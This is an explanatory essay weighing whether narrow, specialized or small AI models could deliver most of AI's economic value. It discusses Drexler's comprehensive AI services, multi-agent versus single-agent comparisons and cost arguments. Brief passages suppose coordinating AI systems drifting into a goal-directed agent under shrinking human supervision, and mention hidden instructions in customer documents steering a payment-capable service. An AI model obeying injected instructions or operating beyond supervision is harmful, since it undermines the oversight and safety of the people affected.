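# Whether narrow or specialized AI can capture most of AI's economic value

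## What counts as narrow AI and as economic value

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that can do only one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the structure of a protein. General-purpose AI, such as the AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can do many unrelated tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recounts that developers built narrow systems for most of the field's history and turned to general-purpose ones only recently. Some researchers think systems built for narrowly defined jobs could deliver most of AI's economic value, while others think most of that value comes from generality itself.

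The dispute matters for safety policy. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, because nobody could control it. He also argues that AI tools without that combination can deliver the benefits people want, which would mean that society would lose little by giving up general AI. If he is wrong about the benefits, society would lose a lot, and the temptation to break any agreement not to build general AI would be strong. Aguirre acknowledges the temptation, writing that companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion yearly output by automating human labour.

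Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) include economic value. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects and criticises several definitions, including this one. Under OpenAI's definition, a large enough collection of bounded systems might count as general. To ask how far value depends on generality, one has to define generality by the range of tasks a system can do and measure value separately.

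### Three senses of "narrow"

The word can describe how developers train a system, what the system can do, or what job its owner gives it.

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it scores well on some objective. Aguirre defines narrow AI partly as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for anything new. But training on a narrow objective can still produce a model with broad abilities. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a chunk of text often about the size of a short word. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow for that reason, as some people do, because predicting text well takes many different abilities, which the model picks up during training.

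A system's abilities after training are a better guide, and most official definitions rest on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "narrow AI" for systems designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or classifying animal species. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five grades of generality instead of a plain split between narrow and general. It puts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in grade 1 (a single speciality). Waymo's driverless car is in grade 2 (a closely related set of tasks), and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are in grade 3 (several unlike domains). Grade 4 covers most human cognitive domains and grade 5 covers all of them. These ratings date from April 2025, and later chatbots would probably get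 higher ones. The scale is useful mainly because anyone who proposes to do without generality then has to say at which grade to stop.

A system can also be narrow only in deployment. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that designs a customer-service chatbot to run on another company's general-purpose model. The model could write code or explain a contract, but instructions and filters keep it to refunds and delivery dates. A shop that buys the chatbot sees a narrow product. That product still depends on a general-purpose model, so the shop's satisfaction is not evidence that such models are unnecessary.

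Fine-tuning and distillation fall between these cases. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular job, such as a hospital's radiology reports. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Either can produce a specialized model, one that does a given job well, and it may keep some of the wider abilities it started with. In its *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission takes the view that most fine-tuning does not legally create a new model. It adds in a separate set of answers that a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task can still count as general-purpose.

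Autonomy is also distinct from generality. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its own next action. Many current agents run on general-purpose models, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car well above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and below it on generality.

### Size, price and open weights

Market commentary often uses "narrow", "small", "cheap" and "open" as if they went together. They frequently don't.

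A small model has few parameters and so costs little to run. The European Commission presumes that a language model is general-purpose if its training takes more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Some leading models have trillions of parameters. The threshold is only indicative, and a model below it can still qualify if it competently does a wide range of tasks. Models that pass the threshold but only transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast weather or play games are not general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

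An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and such a model can still be general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues list Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of them downloadable, as general-purpose language models. A model's price depends on its size, hardware and competition, and a low price is little indication of how many tasks the model can do. A company that replaces an expensive frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) with a cheap open-weight chatbot model is still using a general-purpose model. News of such a switch is therefore evidence about prices but provides almost no evidence about narrow AI.

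Six cases show how the three senses come apart.

| Case | Narrow in training? | Narrow in capability? | Narrow in deployment? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow system |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Yes | Yes, though the latest version is disputed | Yes | Narrow system |
| Driverless car | Largely | Yes, across a bundle of driving tasks | Yes | Narrow system |
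| Small model fine-tuned to sort support tickets | Only in the last stage | Partly; it may keep wider abilities | Yes | Specialized model |
| Frontier model used only in a call centre | No | No | Yes | General-purpose model |
| Cheap open-weight chatbot model | No | No | No | General-purpose model |

Few would dispute that chess engines are narrow AI, and there is good agreement that self-driving cars are too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, covers only general-purpose AI and excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

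AlphaFold is harder to classify. Aguirre lists it as narrow, as does a table of "levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which puts it beside the chess engine Stockfish as "superhuman narrow AI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces that table. Bengio and colleagues, however, count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. The disagreement is about how finely to divide tasks. Biologists would see these as several tasks, but they look like one when the subject is the whole economy. That coarser division makes more sense for the question here, so AlphaFold counts as narrow.

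The ticket-sorter and the call-centre model matter most for the economic argument. They may serve the same customer and even do the same job. The value of both counts towards narrow AI if systems are classified by the job they do. If they are classified by what the model can do, the call-centre model's value counts towards general-purpose AI, and the ticket-sorter has to be classified case by case.

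### Four measures of value

Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 a year on a software firm's support chatbot, and $30,000 of that becomes revenue for the developer whose model the firm uses. If the retailer would have paid up to $250,000, it also gains a surplus of $150,000, the benefit beyond the price (called consumer surplus when the buyer is a consumer). The effect on economic output, the value of everything the economy produces, depends, for example, on whether support staff move to other productive work or just have an easier day.

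Users can benefit from AI tools by far more than they pay for them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They offered each a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, and estimated from the answers that the average user would need $124.50. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. They compare this with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from such tools in 2025, which excludes sales to businesses. Collis had earlier estimated the American benefit for 2024 at $97 billion and revenue at about $7 billion, so that roughly 93% of the gain went to consumers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, gives $183 billion for July 2026.

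These numbers are uncertain because nobody in the survey actually had to give up their chatbot, and people's answers about hypothetical trades are not always reliable. A minority of keen users also raises the average, since half of all users would have accepted about $11. On the other hand, the calculation caps valuations at $500, which lowers the average because 12% refused even that much. Even with a large error, the benefit would be well above the revenue. This fits an older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

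AI can also benefit workers without raising their output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) treats workers as having preferences over tasks, so a tool that shifts their hours towards more fulfilling work makes them better off. It concludes that firms will probably have to reorganise, and reward extra output over saved time, before they see productivity gains. Estimates of AI's effect on output are accordingly modest so far. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projected that AI would raise the level of GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055, but cautioned that its early data were limited. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote that aggregate American data had begun to show signs of a productivity gain.

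None of these measures splits neatly into narrow and general AI, and some lean towards general-purpose AI. The survey question names four general-purpose products, so the $172 billion includes no estimate for narrow systems. Narrow AI's contribution can also be hard to see in revenue figures. A search company sells advertising rather than its ranking model, so the model's contribution is counted as advertising revenue. GDP includes the market output of both kinds of AI but doesn't separate them.

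The measures also suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to build general AI looks at the revenue it can expect, while a government deciding whether to ban it should consider output and the benefits that nobody pays for. If Nordhaus's 3% is even roughly right for AI, a ban could cost society many times what it costs the developers.

### Three readings of the question

"Can narrow AI capture most of the value?" might mean "What share of today's spending goes to narrow systems or specialized models?" This version is the easiest to check, because invoices and surveys provide the data. But the answer depends on what current models can do, since a job that no AI can yet perform attracts no spending, however much it would be worth.

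The question might instead be about the share of all the value AI could eventually create. The answer then depends on which work remains to be automated and whether that work can be divided into separate tasks. If AI eventually takes over much of the world's paid labour, today's AI market is a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of its eventual value.

The question could also mean how much value the world would lose if nobody built general AI. A policymaker weighing a ban needs this answer, which requires a comparison with a hypothetical world without general AI. The loss can differ greatly from general AI's market share, as two made-up examples show. Suppose AI creates value of 100 in some year, 70 through general-purpose models and 30 through narrow systems. Without the general-purpose models, firms might build narrow systems that recover 50 of the missing 70. The loss would then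 be only 20, well below the 70 that came through general-purpose models. Now suppose 80 comes through specialized models and 20 through general-purpose ones, but half of the specialized value comes from models distilled from general-purpose ones. If nothing could replace the general-purpose models in that training, 40 of the 80 would be lost as well. The total loss would be 60, three times the value that came directly through general-purpose models.

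The size of the loss also depends on how much generality is given up. The "tool AI" that Aguirre favours includes general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, under guaranteed human control. His proposal would give up the value that only more capable and more autonomous general systems could add. A ban on all general-purpose models would also put at risk the $183 billion a year in value that American consumers already get from chatbots.

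## Drexler's case that many bounded services can do the work of a general AI

Linking many AI systems that each do a limited job might provide the benefits of general AI. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known version of this idea. At the time, people discussing advanced AI usually pictured a single powerful agent with its own goals, but the AI Drexler saw around him looked more like a growing range of products. He called his alternative comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is an expanding collection of bounded services, some of which create new services.

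Drexler thinks people can get general AI capabilities without building a single self-directed agent. He writes that the "comprehensive" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI, and he later told a critic that services are a way to implement general intelligence rather than a substitute for it. So unless the services themselves can be narrow, his argument doesn't support the view that narrow AI can capture most of AI's value.

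### From research and development to general services

Drexler starts with how companies and universities produce AI. They do it through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a training method, writing a benchmark or testing a prototype. The released system is separate from this process and can be fixed software that learns nothing while people use it. Its developers can collect data from many copies, train a better version centrally and send it out, as makers of driverless cars do. A person has to learn and work with the same brain, but Drexler sees no reason to build AI that way, and so no need for a system that rewrites itself.

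Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described services as work done "in bounded time with bounded resources". Complex services call on simpler ones, as a building contractor calls on electricians and plumbers.

A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation, which ends once the text has been put into another language. A very good translation system would draw on history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps more than any person knows, but would still only translate. A "service" in Drexler's framework might therefore be a narrow system, a specialized model, or a general-purpose model that its owner restricts to one job. This makes the framework flexible, but also easy to misread as a stronger case for narrow AI than it is.

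Drexler next argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate all human tasks, they can gradually automate AI research, since it consists of such tasks. By 2019, programs could already search for better neural network designs and training settings, although people still had to define the options to search. Drexler expected tools like these to speed up the development of further tools, while people moved from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. AI technology as a whole would improve at an accelerating rate without any one system improving itself.

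An automated development process could also supply new services on demand. Some services would interpret a customer's request and ask for clarification, while others would propose designs, build and test a system, and monitor it after release. Drexler regards this as general intelligence. He argues that an intelligence is general if it has an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, and that a collection of services can have this ability even if no single service does.

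A collection of bounded services can supply agents. A driverless car plans and acts, so Drexler counts it as an agent, but its task is bounded. He rejects only the assumption that a general AI must be a single agent.

### Why a single agent would add little

Buyers value AI for what it does, and Drexler thinks this weakens the incentive to build an all-purpose agent. A hospital that wants help caring for patients doesn't need the same system to design spacecraft. If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, the development services can create a new one. An all-purpose agent would need all the same abilities, including the ability to develop new ones, so combining them would save no work and would only hide how the parts fit together.

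Keeping components separate also lets developers test, reuse and replace them, and set one to criticise another. Drexler sees advantages in dividing up knowledge too. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so people learn them in parallel, and he expects machines to do the same. He cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The design allowed up to a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity, and the experts came to specialize without anyone assigning them subjects. But those experts were parts of one model trained as a whole, so the example is better evidence for specialization inside a model than for separate services.

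Drexler also doubts that people in charge will want to hand over large decisions. They may leave tactical choices to AI in markets and on battlefields, where speed matters. But strategic decisions usually allow enough time for people to compare options, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from.

Part of this case is true by definition. Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible. That is fair, because his collection of services includes building AGI agents. But it doesn't settle whether separate services, plus the work of joining them, can do a job as well and as cheaply as one system. Even with weak incentives, he thought people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented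 it, because so many want to see them.

### An insurance claim

Suppose a pipe bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. The owner sends her insurer a form, some photographs and a repair bill for $4,200, and the insurer processes the claim with four services:

- The reading service turns the documents into a record with the policy number, the date, the cause and the amount.
- The checking service compares the record with the policy, which covers sudden leaks but not slow ones, and looks for the same bill in earlier claims.
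- The deciding service subtracts the $500 that the customer must pay herself and recommends a payment of $3,700.
- The paying service sends the money and has no power to change the amount.

A coordinator, which could be ordinary software, passes the record from one service to the next and stops if a service reports low confidence or two results conflict. If the photographs show old mould, for example, the checking service may flag a slow leak, and the coordinator sends the file to a human claims handler. The insurer might also want a person to approve every refusal and every payment above $10,000. Managers would still decide how generous the rules should be, perhaps after asking for estimates of the cost of several versions. With enough burst-pipe claims to learn from, all four services could be narrow systems, and the insurer might get most of the benefit of automation without any general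 AI.

Suppose a customer's robot lawnmower destroys a neighbour's dahlias. The reading service can extract the names and the amount, but the checking service has only dealt with damage to customers' own homes. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. He pictures each service as a tile that covers part of that space, and the lawnmower claim falls into a gap between tiles.

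Drexler suggests several ways to fill such a gap. The coordinator could look for the closest existing service, perhaps one for damage by customers' dogs, and a development service could adapt it. If nothing is close enough, a system that trains new services could make one, though the first use would be slow and would require data and computing power. As a further fallback, Drexler imagines a broader and more resource-intensive layer in which automated AI research searches for new designs, training methods and data.

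This might work well if lawnmower claims are common. If there is only one such claim, building a new service would cost far more than the dahlias are worth, and there would be no past cases to train it on. The insurer would do better to give the claim to a human handler, or to a general-purpose model that can read the liability clause and apply it to an unfamiliar situation. The coordinator also needs some breadth just to recognise that the claim is unusual, because a cruder one might file it under "garden damage" and refuse it.

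Some jobs consist almost entirely of unusual cases. There are few examples for training a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be, and the next technology might resemble none of them. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to make such predictions, but it could probably also replace many of the narrower services. So the value that narrow services can capture depends on how much work is routine and how much it costs to make a new service.

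### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* page lists two 2023 retrospectives on the report, one by the researcher Matthew Barnett and one by Drexler.

Barnett's main objection is that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. He read the report as saying that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest tasks, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training separate models might make sense when training takes little compute, but it is very wasteful if a model needs 10²⁵ operations of training before it performs adequately.

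He illustrates this with invented numbers. If automating any one task costs $1 trillion, companies will work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion, compared with $100 trillion if developers start afresh each time. Many tasks could then be automated at about the same time rather than gradually, one after another.

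Barnett also concludes that AI development will be highly concentrated, because only a few firms will be able to afford the best foundation models. He expects most AI services to descend from a few base models, so a flaw in one could appear throughout the economy. He still expects specialization, because large general models are expensive to run. For example, translation probably needs much less computing power than a chief executive's work, so compressing a model that only has to translate would save money. He thinks Drexler's model needs an update but that its core may well be right.

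The objection is a little unfair to the report, which does discuss fine-tuning a network trained for a similar task. But Drexler also wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default", and he expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across the whole range of human knowledge. Language models have since become general much more readily than he predicted. One model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, so Drexler seems to have been wrong about where generality would come from.

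Drexler had envisioned specialized systems that provide specialized services, but in his retrospective he concedes that language models show how a single general technology can provide many different ones. He thinks this significantly weakens his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, though he doesn't find it decisive. He also thinks that general agents may be easier to reach than he had supposed, and that people will probably develop them.

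But he maintains that his abstract model fits current AI quite well. Developers use fine-tuning and instructions to fit general models to particular jobs, which improves performance, lowers costs and makes behaviour more reliable. He writes that "Generality facilitates specialization." He still knows of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable than equally capable combinations of task-focused ones. He expects the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, eventually doing much the same work as a general agent, but with a structure that people can more easily monitor and control.

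Richard Ngo had raised a related doubt in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), soon after the report appeared. He agreed that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single AI does so across the board, but he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services will converge into something that resembles one goal-directed agent. In the insurance example, this could happen if the insurer told its coordinator to keep both costs and complaints low, and let it choose services, order new ones and settle the exceptions. Each service would remain bounded, but the whole arrangement would pursue a goal over many steps, and the insurer would have a commercial reason to supervise it less and less. This is close to Drexler's own forecast of coordinating services that work like general agents, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how well people will be able to direct such a system.

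Economics offers another way to think about how far services will merge. In *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, a series of posts written up in 2022, TJ and Rose compare advanced AI to an economy in which firms specialize and buy from each other because it is often cheaper than making everything themselves. Economies of scope work in the other direction, by letting one producer add a second product cheaply. A petrol station that already has a building and staff, for example, can easily sell snacks. These savings don't extend across the whole economy, partly because large organisations are hard to coordinate. If they did, a single global monopoly would supply everything. TJ and Rose leave open whether the same limit would apply to AI at every level of intelligence. Barnett's example amounts to a very large economy of scope in training, since each extra job is cheap once the shared model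 exists, but specialization may still be cheaper in everyday use.

The report prompted little follow-up research, possibly because "task" and "service" are hard to define formally. One proposed model defines a service by its inputs, its outputs and the measure of error used to train it, and connects services in a network where people can provide some of them. This model can describe the insurer's system, but it doesn't specify how finely to divide the work.

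### One agent or a team of specialists

Developers now build AI products both as teams of agents and as single agents, so researchers can measure the drawbacks of dividing the work. In a team design, a lead agent hands parts of a job to "subagents", each with its own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). In a single-agent design, one agent does the whole job and loads written instructions, often called skills, when it needs them.

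In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic advised many of its customers to switch from teams of agents to single agents. According to Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide by Diane Sarkis, comparisons across several business systems showed that a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a team of subagents. It also frequently did better than one agent with all its instructions in a single prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. One company found that the dozen specialist subagents in its customer product caused delays and made it hard to keep a consistent style. Sarkis thinks many firms give each department its own subagent and end up with a copy of their organisation chart.

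The trade journalist Patrick Cornelißen describes more of the guide's examples in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). He reports that details disappear whenever one agent summarises its work for another, that different teams write rules that contradict each other, and that each team tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result. The burst-pipe claim could easily go wrong in the first way. If the reading service reduces a photograph to "water damage, kitchen floor", the checking service will have no information about the mould.

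Anthropic sells large general-purpose models, so it has an interest in persuading customers that one capable model can replace many specialists. But it also charges by the token, and teams of agents tend to use more tokens, so this advice could reduce its revenue per task. The guide offers little evidence and names no customers. The clearest result Cornelißen mentions is that one customer measured the single agent as about twice as fast.

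Independent comparisons give broadly similar results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) tested six multi-agent systems against a matched single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. Only one scored higher than the single agent, and its lead was within the uncertainty of a single run. The other five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points lower and cost more relative to their accuracy. All the systems ran on GPT-4.1, a fairly old model. In a separate test, a system that devised its workflow during the task scored over 20 points higher than a team with fixed roles, although differences between the underlying models may explain some of that gap.

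Newer models benefit slightly more from working in teams, but at a high price. For *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI ran GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that customers who want better results should also consider paying for more reasoning by a single agent.

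Much of the benefit of using a team of agents on larger programming jobs came from checking and a fresh start, which don't require a team. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build entire programs from specifications and found that subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told a single agent to examine a working reference program first recovered most of that larger gain for a fraction of the cost. The team's advantage shrank with GPT-6.1 Sol because the newer model checked its own work more when it ran alone. Single agents also made faster early progress on long jobs when they periodically started again with an empty conversation. Teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter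 functions.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reached a similar view from practice. He recommends subagents mainly to save space in the main agent's context, because that agent can debug and review its own output if it has enough tokens left.

These findings weaken Drexler's claim that dividing complex work among specialists has great advantages. They don't refute it, because a typical "specialist" in these teams is a general-purpose model with particular instructions. Such a team has the drawbacks of dividing the work but gains no separately trained expertise. A model trained on millions of insurance documents might still read them better than any general agent, and none of these comparisons tests that. The two comparisons that used the newest models, by Vals AI and Zhang, also cover only coding, so their results may not carry over to work such as insurance claims.

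Some reasons to separate services have little to do with skill. Sarkis recommends subagents for verification, for parallel work, and for cases where different parts of a system need different permissions. For example, an insurer probably shouldn't let the service that reads customers' documents also send money, however capable the model is, because a dishonest customer could hide instructions in a document. Drexler's clear interfaces may also help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that cooperate well when they use each other like tools but poorly when they have to work as peers.

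### If most services run on the same few models

Suppose all four of the insurer's services run on one general-purpose model, each with its own instructions. Much of Drexler's picture still holds, because each service has a bounded job and the insurer can test it, limit its powers and keep a person in charge of difficult decisions. The lawnmower claim becomes easier to defend, since a new service may now require only a page of instructions. Creating services on demand was one of the more speculative parts of Drexler's argument in 2019, and foundation models have made it much cheaper.

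Drexler's doubts about the value of a single self-directed agent also still hold, though less strongly. One model can do thousands of separate jobs without pursuing any goal that connects them, so the usefulness of general models is not in itself a reason to build such an agent. But these agents have become easier to build, and the comparisons with teams suggest that a single agent can often do a whole job better than he expected.

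Sharing an underlying model does the most damage to the services' independence. Drexler wants systems to check one another and considers their diversity essential. Suppose the checking service misses 5% of invalid claims, and the insurer adds a second checker that also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of invalid claims will get past both. If both run on the same model and misread the same clause in the same way, the figure could be as high as 5%, and the second checker would add cost without catching any more invalid claims. Drexler replies in his retrospective that developers can make models differ through training, fine-tuning and prompts. Separate training could help a lot, but different prompts alone probably won't remove a misunderstanding that comes from the underlying model.

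Drexler located generality in the whole collection of services, but much of it now lies inside a few models that the services share. The insurer's four services are therefore narrow only in deployment, and without the shared model all four would stop working until someone rebuilt them on something else. Rebuilding the bill-reading service would probably be affordable, since thousands of companies need one. Most of the work on the lawnmower claim and other one-off claims would go back to people. Drexler's case is therefore a fairly good argument that the economy can do without a single autonomous agent, but a much weaker one that it can do without general-purpose models.

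## The case that specialized models are better and cheaper at a given job

Drexler's insurer could run its four services on one general-purpose model, with a page of instructions for each job, or train a separate model for each. Training separate models takes more work, so it makes sense only if they do the job better, or equally well for less money.

### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that limited resources favor specialization. A developer has a finite amount of energy for training. If it concentrates that energy on a finite set of tasks, it should do better on them than a rival that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because the rival's energy per task approaches zero. The researchers see the same pattern in biology, where a generalist species has traits suited to many environments but the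 ideal combination for none, and in markets, where buyers neglect products that are too costly or inaccurate for the job.

According to the paper, AI can be extremely useful without being general, because people are already useful without being general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet a fairly simple computer program can beat him. People also can't echolocate. In the paper's view, evolution specialized humans for tasks that mattered to survival, and we feel general only because we don't notice our blind spots.

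Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this view in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis considers brains extremely general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they doubt, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

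Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn in principle, and his critics about what it can learn in practice. Neither standard matters much to employers. Humans collectively do almost all paid work, so a system with human breadth would already be about as general as today's economy requires. Humans can't echolocate, which is a good reason not to call them universal, but it doesn't help show that a model restricted to one job could be worth nearly as much as a broad one.

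### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

The paper's mathematical support comes from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that look for a good option by trying some of the available ones. Let two methods, a₁ and a₂, each try m different options, and let d be the list of values they find. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where f is a possible problem, meaning a way of assigning a value to every option, and the sum runs over all possible problems. In other words, any two methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same.

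A small example shows why. Suppose that each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. One method opens the boxes from left to right, and another starts in the middle and chooses the next box based on what it finds. Each method finds a prize on its first try in four of the eight arrangements. Since the contents of one box give no information about the others, neither method can gain an advantage on later picks.

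This changes when some arrangements are more likely than others. If prizes usually come in neighbouring pairs, a method that looks next to each prize will do better than one that doesn't. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, and write that better performance requires assumptions about the class of problems. They use the theorem mainly against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable, and it works well against those.

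The theorem gives much less support to the claim that specialized models do better on the problems people pay for. Almost all possible problems are patternless, like guessing the next entry in a list of random numbers, and nobody pays for solutions to them. Paid tasks have a lot of structure in common. Contracts, support tickets and medical notes, for example, all use human language to describe people, dates and causes. The theorem doesn't rule out that a method suited to this structure could beat its rivals on all three. It also compares methods, whereas customers buy trained models, and the makers of specialized and general-purpose language models mostly use the same methods.

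The claim depends on whether learning one task helps or harms performance on another, and both happen. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity and training on one makes it worse at another, but they acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other. They also allow that a general system might match a protein-folding specialist if it specialized internally, as the translation system Drexler cites does. This exception is large because the customer would still be buying a general-purpose model.

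The argument from scarcity also assumes that both developers have the same budget. Suppose a legal-software company spends $10 million training a legal model from scratch, while a general developer spends $2 billion on training, only 1% of which is useful for legal work. That 1% is still worth $20 million, and customers in every other trade help pay for it. The legal company's best response would be to take the general model, if it can get it, and spend its $10 million training it further for legal work.

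Goldfeder and colleagues recommend something close to this. They propose that researchers replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new, and they want such systems to acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data before specializing. This is a case for specialized models made from a very broad learner, which Drexler would count as general because it can keep developing new abilities.

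### Why a specialist might cost less

Belcak and colleagues (2025) make the best-known cost argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from Nvidia. They observe that agents mostly use language models to repeat a few specialized tasks with little variation. Developers write careful instructions that restrict a general-purpose model to a small part of its abilities, but they still pay to run the whole model. A small model fine-tuned for the same tasks might do as well. It might also format its answers more reliably, because the software around an agent usually expects a single format, and a model that has learned only that format is less likely to use another.

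"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and arithmetic. For this it cites a survey of small models and three online articles rather than its own measurements. The range is roughly what you would expect from size alone. If a model uses all its parameters for every token, one with 70 billion does 10 times as much arithmetic as one with 7 billion, and one with 175 billion does 25 times as much. But many recent large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token, less than two and a half times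 as many as the 7-billion-parameter model, although it needs far more memory.

The estimate also leaves out the costs of running one's own service. Hardware costs the same when idle, and a specialized model that serves one company is harder to keep busy than a general one that serves thousands. Someone also has to set the model up and maintain it. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that "the jury is still out", though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models.

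Their other well-known figures are estimates of the share of large-model calls that specialized small models could take over in three open-source agent frameworks. The estimates are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with separate roles for managers and engineers; 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates computer programs from screenshots. They based each estimate on a list of what the framework uses language models for and their judgment of which uses were routine. They didn't test the estimates by swapping in small models and counting the errors.

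Even if the percentages are right, they are shares of calls, not of value. The calls that Belcak and colleagues would leave to large models at first include software architecture, debugging, long conversations and recovery from unexpected errors. An automated software company that couldn't debug its programs would probably lose more than 40% of its usefulness. Routine calls may also be shorter, so their share of the bill may be smaller than their share of calls.

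Nvidia's paper "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" answers the most common objection, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Studies of how performance grows with size usually keep the model's design fixed and ignore fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens when a developer adapts a small model to one task. Finding out requires direct tests, but many of the results the paper cites compare small models with older or mid-sized ones, and two of the seven model families it lists are Nvidia's own.

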